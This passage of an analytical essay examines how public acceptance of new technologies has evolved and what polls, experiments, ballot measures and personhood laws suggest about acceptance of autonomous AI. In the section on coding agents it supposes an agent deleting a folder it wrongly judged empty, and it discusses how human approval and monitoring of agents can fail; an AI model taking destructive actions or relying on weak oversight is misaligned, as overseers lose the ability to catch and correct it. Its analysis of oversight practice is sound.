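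Americans also approved of IVF before they could have become used to it. Gallup began interviewing ten days after the first IVF baby was born, when there was no other in the world. News of a healthy child and a happy couple may have influenced people's answers.

Their approval also had strict limits. In a Harris poll of 1,501 American women that same week, 52% approved of the procedure, 24% disapproved and the rest were mostly unsure. About 85% thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, but only 21% would offer it to unmarried couples and 11% to gay people. In addition, 63% wanted to prohibit it until further tests had established its effect on birth defects. Among women who disapproved, the most common reason was that it was unnatural.

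Support for IVF grew over the following decades. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that the share of Australians in favour of IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. In the United States, Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found that 82% called IVF morally acceptable in 2024.

Some of the American increase could have come from younger generations replacing older ones. In August 1978, 71% of adults under 30 favoured IVF, compared with 47% of those aged 50 or over. If the under-30s had kept their views and every later generation had shared them, approval would have risen from 60% to about 70% by 2024 without anyone changing their mind. The rest of the apparent rise could have come from people changing their minds, later generations being even more favourable, or Gallup asking a different question.

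Opinion on embryos seems to have changed much less. In 1978, 45% of the women in the Harris poll would have let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, and 40% would not. In 2024, 49% of American adults thought it was moral to destroy frozen embryos created by IVF, and 43% disagreed. The questions and samples differ, but Americans were still almost evenly divided after 46 years. Most of them accepted IVF without resolving their moral disagreement about destroying embryos, one of the main objections to it. People could likewise come to accept medical AI while still disagreeing about whether a machine should ever make a decision about someone's life.

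### Cloning and nuclear power

Bailey expected cloning to follow the same path, with most people accepting human cloning as ethical once the first healthy clone was born. In February 1997, just after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, CNN/Time's *America* (1997) reported that 74% of Americans thought human cloning was against God's will and 89% thought it morally unacceptable. Two-thirds thought even cloning animals was a bad idea.

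Nobody has produced a human clone, so Bailey's prediction remains untested. Cloned animals exist, and some people pay to have a dead pet cloned. Yet Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that only 27% of Americans considered cloning animals morally acceptable in May 2026. This is the lowest figure since Gallup began asking in 2001, after holding fairly steady for most of that time. Cloning humans is still among the practices Americans find least acceptable.

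The same poll shows that acceptance of a familiar technology can fall. The contraceptive pill had been on sale since 1960, yet the share of Americans who consider birth control morally acceptable dropped by at least six percentage points in a year, to 83%, also a record low.

Nuclear power is a better test than cloning of how familiarity affects opinion, because millions of people have used nuclear electricity or lived near a reactor, while hardly anyone has dealt with a cloned animal. Germany generated nuclear power for about sixty years, sped up its planned phase-out after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and closed its last reactors in 2023. By then an energy crisis had made the closures unpopular with many Germans, so opinion had shifted again and still not settled.

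### Why acceptance differed

Several differences might explain these outcomes. IVF had an obvious personal benefit. *'Now She's Just an Ordinary Baby'*, a study of the British press in 1978, describes how newspapers focused on one couple's happiness rather than on laboratory techniques and what else those might lead to. Life insurance also had a recognisable beneficiary, such as a widow who could keep her house. Nuclear electricity, by contrast, is the same to the customer as electricity from coal. A cloned dog benefits its owner and hardly anyone else.

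People also have more control over their exposure to some technologies than to others. A couple who object to IVF don't have to use it, but a family living near a reactor can avoid it only by moving away or getting it closed. The people at risk are often not the ones who benefit. A power company may sell electricity to a whole country while people in one district worry about an accident.

Accidents, especially early ones, also affect how people feel about a technology. *A Baby Named Louise* quotes Brown's autobiography, where she says it is hard to tell what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability. Doctors performed more than 60 tests on her in her first days to prove to sceptics that she was healthy. Her parents' newspaper deal promised the full fee only if she had no serious disability. Nuclear power, by contrast, had serious accidents, including the explosion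 at Chernobyl in 1986 and the later accident at Fukushima.

Explanations are easy to find once we know the outcomes, and a handful of cases can't show how much each difference mattered. Cars complicate the explanations. Most societies have accepted them, even though pedestrians can't opt out of traffic and road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide. Cars give drivers large, immediate benefits, and most adults in rich countries drive or ride in them. Perhaps people will accept a technology despite constant accidents if enough of those in danger also benefit from it.

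If so, people will accept some uses of autonomous AI much sooner than others. A programmer who lets an AI system write code benefits from the system, chooses when to use it and sees many of its mistakes. When an employer uses AI to reject job applications, the employer saves time, while applicants can't easily opt out and may never learn that the system made a mistake. Familiarity might make programmers more comfortable with AI and applicants more resentful of it.

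### Handing work to a coding agent

Programmers have already had some time to get used to autonomous AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use Claude Code, a program that lets the company's AI write and run software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as changing a file, but users can turn on full automatic approval.

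New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned this on in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and Claude's next stop.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners read and approve each proposed action, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong.

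Suppose the agent is about to delete a folder that it has wrongly identified as empty. A user who approves each action can refuse, as long as they read the request carefully instead of clicking "yes" out of habit. A user who monitors the agent may notice only after the folder is gone. They can then stop it from deleting anything else, and can restore the folder if there is a backup.

Monitoring works well for software because programmers can test and review code before releasing it. Anthropic warns that the shift to monitoring may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the AI's work takes as much expertise as doing it. A doctor monitoring a prescribing system might not find an error until after the patient had taken the drug.

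The two averages don't prove that the same people stopped approving actions and kept watching. Some experienced users might let Claude run and never look, while others approve every step and interrupt often. An interruption rate of 9% still leaves about ten turns in eleven uninterrupted, and The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrected Claude. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others came because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

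Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful if it asks at the right moments, but it makes a person's say depend partly on the AI recognising when it needs their input. In products that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds.

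### Do users change, or do the cautious ones leave?

People who dislike a product tend to stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions with Claude Code are a selected group. They are twice as willing as new users to let it work alone, but that difference may not come entirely from using it.

The share of users who always use automatic approval can rise even if nobody changes their behaviour. If 200 of 1,000 new users always use it and 800 never do, the share starts at 20%. If 150 of the first group and 225 of the second reach 750 sessions, it doubles to 40% (150 out of 375). Anthropic takes the gradual rise in its own figures as a sign that users steadily came to trust the product more, but a gradual loss of cautious users would produce the same curve.

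The group at 750 sessions must also have been very heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These users may have had harder projects than others or worked for firms with strong reasons to delegate. Anthropic acknowledges that harder projects could also explain the extra interruptions, and that some users may have preferred automatic approval from the start and only later changed the default setting.

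Experience probably did change some people. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People who see an agent succeed more often have good reason to check it less, even if their values stay the same. To separate the effect of experience from that of selection, researchers would have to follow the same users from their first session and count those who left.

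### Riding in a self-driving car

The same difficulty arises with self-driving cars. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of people who have ridden in one trust the technology, compared with 30% of people who haven't. The 40-point gap has two parts:

gap = change in riders' trust because of the ride + difference that would have existed anyway

If 60% of the riders already trusted self-driving cars before their first trip, and nothing else changed their minds, the ride accounts for only 10 of the 40 points. The other 30 come from differences between the people who chose to ride and those who didn't. Early riders are likely to enjoy new technology and live in cities with a driverless taxi service, while anyone frightened of the cars can call an ordinary taxi. Surveying everyone only once can't separate the effect of riding from these earlier differences, even with data on age, income and home city,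 because curiosity and nervousness are harder to measure.

The gap could exist even if riding reduced trust. If 80% of riders had trusted the cars beforehand and 70% did afterwards, riders would still be far more trusting than everyone else.

A randomized trial would give much better evidence of whether riding in self-driving cars changes how people feel about them. Researchers could recruit people who have never ridden in one, offer free rides to a random half, and survey everyone at the start and again a few months later. Some people would decline the rides, so researchers would need to compare everyone who was offered rides with everyone who wasn't. Counting only those who accepted would bias the result, because they may already have felt more positive about the cars. Without such a trial, a difference in attitudes between riders and non-riders does not show that riding caused it, though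 an uneventful ride may well reassure people.

A trial of free rides in self-driving cars would measure only how passengers feel about them. Cyclists, pedestrians and taxi drivers also experience the cars, without having chosen to. A passenger may remember a comfortable trip, while a cyclist remembers a car that stopped across the cycle lane and a taxi driver thinks about lost fares. As the cars become common, all of these people will become more familiar with them, but the taxi driver may like them less each year. People can also use a technology more while trusting it less, as many young people now do with AI.

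## What people of different ages now think of autonomous AI

American polls fitted a popular forecast about AI well in 2021, but they now contradict it. The forecast is that people who grow up with AI will be comfortable with it and stay comfortable as they age. Cohort replacement would then spread acceptance through the population, even if no older person changed their mind.

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked Americans every year since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited:

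| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

In 2021, adults under 30 were the least concerned age group, 12 points below people aged 65 and over. By 2026 that gap had narrowed to 4 points, and adults under 30 were more concerned than people aged 50 to 64. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%.

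Between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became widely known, concern rose by 13 to 16 points at every age, a clear period effect. After 2024 the age groups diverged, with concern rising by another 16 points among the under-30s and falling by 9 among people aged 50 to 64. Concern among all adults has hardly changed since 2023 because these changes roughly cancel out.

### Whether the young changed their minds

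The under-30 group covers ages 18 to 29, so about five twelfths of its 2021 members had turned 30 by 2026, and people who had since turned 18 had taken their place. The newcomers might simply be more worried than the people they replaced.

To test this, suppose that everyone who was in the group in both years kept the same view, and that 31% of them were concerned throughout. If *n* is the percentage of newcomers who are concerned, then

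55 = (7/12 × 31) + (5/12 × n)

which makes *n* about 89. Nearly nine in ten people aged 18 to 22 would have to be more concerned than excited, far more than in any age group Pew has recorded. Many of the people who stayed in the group must therefore have changed their minds.

The calculation assumes that people aged 18 to 24 in 2021 were as concerned as under-30s overall. If 40% of that younger group had been concerned, only 76% of the newcomers would need to be. But then just 18% of people aged 25 to 29 could have been concerned in 2021, and so large a gap between people only a few years apart is hard to believe.

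The change in the last year is even harder to explain by turnover. Only about a twelfth of the group was new in 2026. If everyone else had stayed at 47% and every newcomer had been concerned, the total would have been 51%, but Pew found 55%. This comparison is uncertain because only some of the 3,488 adults Pew interviewed in 2026 were under 30, and the figure for that group could easily be a few points off in either year.

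However, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey conducted with Bentley University, found much the same thing. It reports that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024. Turnover in this age group could have raised the 2025 figure to 41% at most. Among all adults, the share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%, so a reader of the 2025 poll could have concluded that Americans were getting used to AI.

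### Why this says little about 2050

A forecast based on the views of young adults in 2021 would have been wrong within five years. A forecast of lasting hostility based on the 2026 figures could fail just as quickly. Most attitudes change slowly, but one that moves by 16 points in two years has not settled.

Today's under-30s will be between 42 and 53 in 2050. If adult life lasts 60 years, they will make up about a fifth of adults, and people who are now children or not yet born will make up another two fifths. If today's under-30s kept an extra 10 points of concern until 2050, it would raise the national average by only 2 points.

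A further difficulty is that polls cannot fully separate the effects of age, period and cohort. A person's birth year is the survey year minus their age, so anyone who knows two of these numbers knows the third. Suppose that concern follows a straight line in each of them:

concern = a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year + constant

Replacing birth year with survey year minus age gives

concern = (a − c) × age + (p + c) × survey year + constant

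Researchers can estimate only *a* − *c* and *p* + *c* from survey data, however many surveys they run. They need an extra assumption to work out *a*, *p* and *c* individually.

The choice of assumption can completely change a forecast. In a hypothetical country, concern in any one survey is half a point higher for each extra year of age, and concern at any given age rises by one point a year. All the explanations below fit these data perfectly. The last column shows how average concern would change between 2026 and 2050 if events stopped affecting it, the effects of ageing and birth year continued, and the mix of ages stayed the same.

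| Explanation | a (ageing) | p (events) | c (birth year) | Change by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and events both raise concern | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| Ageing raises concern, and each new cohort is more worried | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | +24 points |
| Events raise concern, but each new cohort is calmer | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −12 points |

Sudden changes, such as the jump between 2022 and 2023, are easier to interpret than steady trends, because ageing and generational turnover are too slow to cause them. The continued rise in concern among the young after 2024 is harder to explain. Recent events may have affected them more than other people, in which case their concern could fade when circumstances improve. Or those events may have changed this cohort's views for life. Both explanations fit the polls so far, and it will take decades to tell which is right.

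### Using AI while expecting harm from it

Young people worry about AI even though it is familiar to them. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey that asked 5,119 US adults how they used chatbots and how they expected AI to affect society over the next 20 years.

| Age | Ever use chatbots | Use them daily | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect | Not sure |
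|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 35% | 15% | 21% |

The remaining people in each group expected good and bad effects in equal measure.

Optimism is rare at every age. The young are more pessimistic than the old partly because fewer of them are undecided. Among those who gave a definite answer, 52% of under-30s and 44% of people aged 65 and over expected a negative effect. Leaving out the undecided therefore cuts the gap from 13 points to 8. If older people become more familiar with AI and make up their minds, some will probably become pessimists too.

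Heavy chatbot use doesn't seem to explain young adults' pessimism about AI. People aged 30 to 49 are at least as likely to use chatbots daily, yet they are 9 percentage points less likely to expect AI to harm society.

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports how more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29 feel about AI. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who said AI made them feel excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. The share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. There was no clear change in how much they used AI, with about half using it at least weekly in both years.

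Young people who use AI every day feel much better about it than those who never do. Among daily users, 44% were excited and 18% were angry, while among non-users 4% were excited and 59% were angry. Some of this gap may come from who chooses to use AI, as with passengers in self-driving cars. But even among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points in a year, so any positive effect of regular use was too small to offset the general decline.

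Gallup also asked employed people in this age group which kind of work they would trust most. About 69% chose work done by a person without AI, 28% chose work done by a person using AI, and almost nobody chose work done by AI alone. This question comes closer to asking about autonomous AI than most polls do, but it is imperfect because people could pick only one answer. Someone who would happily let an AI system book travel or sort invoices alone might still trust a careful colleague more.

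Attitudes toward AI are unlikely to have cooled because of poor performance. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people at driving a car fell by 7 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. The share fell by 6 points for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Yet in the last of those years, Americans became more likely to think AI does more harm than good. Patients may welcome a more capable AI, but it may threaten trainees who hope to make diagnoses for a living.

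### How much of the worry is about jobs

In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that young people may be getting angrier because AI is dimming the prospects of entry-level workers. Pew's figures are consistent with this. McClain and Park also report how many people in each age group expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, and the groups in which that belief spread most are also those in which concern rose most:

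| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 → 2026 | Change | Change in concern about AI, 2024 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% → 73% | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% → 74% | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | 58% → 63% | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69% → 72% | +3 | −9 |

Four age groups are too few to prove much, and people who dislike AI for some other reason may become more willing to believe that it will destroy jobs. Jobs can't be the whole explanation, because people aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect job losses but the most likely to be concerned about AI. Most of them have retired, so any worry they have about employment is mainly about other people's jobs.

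Young people outside the United States have similar fears about work. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) describes a European Commission survey of 18 member states in which fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated people. The article also notes that the AI boom coincided with a weak labour market. Young people may therefore blame AI for a job shortage that has other causes, and their concern might ease if hiring recovered.

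Fear for one's job is a different objection from the belief that machines shouldn't act without human approval. An accountant who fears unemployment might welcome autonomous AI if her income were secure. A patient who believes that only a human should decide whether to operate would still object, however rich the country became. Human supervision would not necessarily reassure the accountant, because one clerk could approve the work of an AI system that had replaced twenty others.

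Pew's question about concern and excitement doesn't distinguish between the accountant and the patient. It is about the use of AI in daily life, which could bring to mind anything from homework to weapons. The rise from 31% to 55% is good evidence that young Americans feel worse about AI, but it doesn't show that they have become more opposed to machine autonomy.

### What changes when an AI is autonomous

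Experiments can separate reactions to autonomy from reactions to AI in general. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and finds information. The researchers varied whether the text described Corion as autonomous and whether it described it as *sentient*, meaning able to sense and feel.

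The autonomous Corion could switch itself on and choose its own goals. In one passage it noticed a cool breeze, dropped its plan to do calculations and read about wind instead. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone turned it on. The sentient Corion enjoyed the breeze, and the non-sentient one felt nothing. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be, how well people should treat AI systems and whether governments should ban certain advanced forms of AI.

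In the first experiment, which varied only autonomy, participants who read the autonomous version rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 among those who read the other version. They also rated the harm AI might do higher, but the difference was much smaller, about half a point on a seven-point scale. Autonomy also raised perceived harm in the two later experiments that varied both features. In the largest, with 1,451 people, it accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in answers.

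Sentience had less consistent effects on perceived harm. It increased perceived harm in the one experiment that varied sentience alone, but had no clear effect in the two that varied both sentience and autonomy. This may be because people who read only that an AI has feelings assume it also makes its own decisions, and find those decisions threatening.

When an experiment varied both sentience and autonomy, sentience did more to make people think that AI systems deserve fair and respectful treatment. The difference was small in the largest experiment, and autonomy had the larger effect in the two experiments that varied one feature each. The evidence that people care more about sentient AI is somewhat weaker than the evidence that they fear autonomous AI more.

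Describing Corion as autonomous did not change support for bans in any of the experiments. However, the questions about bans covered things such as AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI, which gave participants little opportunity to support strict limits on autonomous systems. The result is therefore weak evidence that people can find autonomy threatening without wanting to outlaw it.

Corion's autonomy also differs from most kinds that societies will have to make decisions about. Corion abandons its task to follow its own interests, with no serious consequences. A system that prescribes drugs without a doctor's approval pursues a goal that people gave it, but takes consequential actions alone. People might find this system less alarming than Corion because it does as it is told, or more alarming because it could kill someone. To forecast how much authority people will grant AI, researchers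 would need to vary the decision at stake and whether a human can reverse it, and compare the reactions of different age groups.

### Support for bans and for rights

The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asks nationally representative samples of Americans about AI systems that might have feelings. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024.

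Moral concern for the welfare of AI rose over part of the same period, between 2021 and 2023, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026). In the 2023 survey, 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38% supported giving it legal rights. The summary doesn't include results from the institute's 2025 survey of Americans.

People can consistently want to ban sentient AI and also want any that exists to be treated well. Those who think such a system could suffer have a reason to stop companies from making one, much as someone who cares about dogs might want to close a puppy farm. Support for a ban therefore doesn't always come from hostility to AI, and people who support one may still accept autonomous systems that feel nothing.

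The AIMS trend is less certain than Pew's. The 2024 sample had 1,099 people, so a change of 4 points between two surveys could be due to chance. The researchers also advise caution. The full rise of 8 points in three years is more than cohort replacement could produce, which suggests that some people changed their minds.

The Corion experiments recruited participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and the survey also found that Prolific users differ from Americans in general in their views of AI. In 2024 the AIMS researchers put the same questions to 1,510 Prolific users. Of these, 57% supported a ban on sentient AI, 9 percentage points less than in the representative sample, and they saw less risk in AI. They were also more likely to have had a conversation with an AI system (64%, compared with 29% of the representative sample). Because the Corion experiments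 assigned descriptions at random, they still show that the descriptions affected participants, but the effects could be larger or smaller among Americans in general.

### AI companions and young people in other countries

Some young people treat AI as company, which might lead them to accept it in a way that polls about jobs would not measure. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar proportion with AI companions in a separate study of 11 countries. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

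Survey results on how young people relate to chatbots depend heavily on the question. In Pew's February survey, 7% of American adults under 30 said they used chatbots for companionship and 20% for emotional support or advice. In Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), 46% of American teenage boys and 33% of girls saw chatbots as a potential friend. Teenagers may be warmer towards chatbots than people in their twenties, but a teenager who sees a chatbot as a potential friend may never have used one for companionship.

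For most young people, AI companions don't seem to have replaced human ones. In the Gallup study, about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average, but the study can't show whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else caused both.

Having an AI companion is also different from accepting autonomous AI. A teenager who tells a chatbot about a break-up gives it no authority over anyone, and she may be appalled by a machine marking her exams. Companionship seems more likely to affect opinions about AI's legal standing, because a companion that appears to have feelings might make people think about how to treat it. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*, a survey of 353 such people in September 2025, found that 38% thought very advanced AI should have limited rights,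 another 8% thought it should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, and about a third thought no AI should have legal rights. The respondents had chosen to talk to AI about their mental health, so they may already have been unusually sympathetic to it.

American attitudes may be a poor guide to what young people elsewhere think. In the Gallup study, only 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with about 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil. But people who use AI more don't necessarily like it more, since a student might use it every day because her classmates do and still wish that nobody had invented it.

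Even among young people with AI companions, feelings differ widely between countries. Almost half of those in Australia called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Both groups belong to the same generation and answered in the same year, so growing up with AI doesn't lead everyone to feel the same way about it.

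## How public feeling reaches governments and companies

Young Americans have become much more worried about AI since 2024, but officials and managers decide whether an AI system audits tax returns or answers a bank's phone calls. A government may therefore rely on autonomous AI even if its people dislike it, or keep restrictions from an earlier, more anxious generation after people have stopped minding it.

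### Why a majority may not get its way

A single issue rarely decides an election, so an opinion matters to politicians mainly if people would change their vote because of it. Suppose that 70% of voters want a law requiring a human to approve every decision about welfare benefits, and 30% oppose it. Most supporters care more about prices and hospitals, and only 2% of all supporters would switch parties over the law. Opponents include people whose businesses depend on automated decisions, and 10% of all opponents would switch. A party that backs the law would gain 1.4% of the electorate and lose 3%, even though most voters want the law.

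Organised groups can also shape a law that most people want. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that as states push to regulate chatbots, technology companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho, five of which exempted chatbots inside another service. Parents who wanted such a law could see it pass without knowing that it doesn't cover the chatbot in an app their child uses.

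Competition between states encourages looser rules. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost approaching $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). National governments worry about falling behind other countries and may limit regulation by their own regions. *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations* (Eger, 2026) reports that most of the state's attempts to regulate AI stalled in 2026 after President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation. Other states pressed on with regulation, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

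A law can stay in force after its supporters lose their majority, because its opponents need a majority of their own to repeal it and may not care enough to assemble one. It can therefore outlast the public mood that produced it by decades, particularly if it places little burden on anyone.

### Data centres on the ballot

A local ballot measure avoids several of these obstacles. Voters answer a single question, and each vote counts equally, however much the voter cares about the issue. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states voted on 41 local measures on restricting data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

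The data centre industry lost all but one of the ballot measures covered in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there approved outright bans, and four others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the votes in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory, so they showed public disapproval without legally restricting data centres.

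In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Yet the state has no substantial AI regulations, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, expected none to pass in 2026, although members of both parties were working on them. Ohioans could block a data centre in their own town more easily than they could get a law regulating AI.

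It is less clear that they were voting about AI. Trapnell mentions worries about water, electricity, noise and land. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisations had waged for years. In Texas, where data centres featured in many Democratic campaigns, a local organiser told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state giving billions to data centres while schools closed. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control and the economic impact of AI.

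Suppose a company built its own power plant, used no drinking water and cut its neighbours' electricity bills. People who had voted because of their bills would no longer have a reason to object, but people who expected AI to take their jobs would object as much as before. The results don't show how many voters belonged to each group. Some measures didn't single out AI, such as one in Wisconsin that requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million.

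The votes seem to have been mostly about protecting household budgets and local surroundings. They also reflect lasting values, such as fairness about who puts up with pollution, but people would apply those values equally to a chemical plant. The votes are weak evidence of whether the same towns would let an AI system mark exams or prescribe drugs.

A local ban also does little to limit how people use AI. Someone in Piqua, Ohio, can vote to keep data centres out and still use a chatbot, because the computers that run it can be anywhere. If enough places refused data centres, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, which would hold back supervised tools as well as autonomous systems.

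### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Since 2022, legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills to deny AI *legal personhood* (the legal standing that companies have) or to declare that AI cannot be conscious, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted bans on AI personhood.

AI was a minor concern in the earliest of these laws. Idaho's statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" but preserves it for existing companies. According to Deseret News, the law's sponsor said people were seeking personhood for nonhuman entities to limit access to natural resources. The law was partly a defence of ranchers, miners and others who use land, and it passed before most people had used a chatbot.

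Sponsors elsewhere had other motives. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* reports that the North Dakota sponsor feared groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to strip legislatures and courts of power. An Ohio legislator cited the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. An Oklahoma sponsor told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. A Kentucky Democrat proposed a bill to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

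Some of these motives will probably last longer than others. People have believed for many centuries that humans have a special status, and they will want someone held responsible for serious harm as long as machines can cause it. Suspicion of one organisation in Switzerland seems less likely to last. But the laws don't depend on their sponsors' reasons, so Idaho's would remain in force even if people forgot the argument about natural resources.

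The votes were more one-sided than public opinion appears to be. Tennessee's bill passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2, though it had not become law by September. Yet in the 2023 AIMS survey, 38% of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI. The comparison is rough, because the survey asked people to imagine an AI with feelings and both states are more conservative than the country, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

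Organisation may be part of the answer. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these bills, finds almost identical text in many of them and ample evidence of coordination between states. It also finds virtually no organised opposition, so a legislator who voted no would have annoyed the bill's supporters and gained little support from anyone else.

The laws against AI personhood have little immediate effect, since AI systems have no legal rights to lose. AI Frontiers says the laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far when it argues that the laws close the question permanently. But someone would have to want the repeal. AI systems can't vote, and today's companies can use them without making them legal persons.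 A data centre ban obstructs businesses that have billions of dollars to spend and a strong reason to fight it, so the personhood laws may last longer even if far fewer voters care about them.

These laws also leave most kinds of partnership unrestricted. Denying an AI system legal standing doesn't stop an Idaho hospital from letting it diagnose patients or a company from letting it set prices. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws don't settle whether AI agents could run a corporation, which is already a legal person. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would have barred AI from holding corporate office.

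### What a promise of human control rules out

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will try to negotiate during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four parts:

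- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to expert advice and recent events more than to any visible public campaign. The government's AI Security Institute had written to him that there was no known way to ensure a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). The week before, hackers had attacked Britain's work and pensions ministry. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham saw evidence of AI assistance in the attack.

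Alarm about one cyberattack will fade, but the wish to be able to stop a dangerous machine is more likely to last, and people with very different politics can share it. But "control" is a general term, high on the ladder of description from Hanson's song example, so governments could promise it and mean different things. For example, a system that prescribes drugs by itself could satisfy the first part of Burnham's plan if doctors monitored it and could switch it off.

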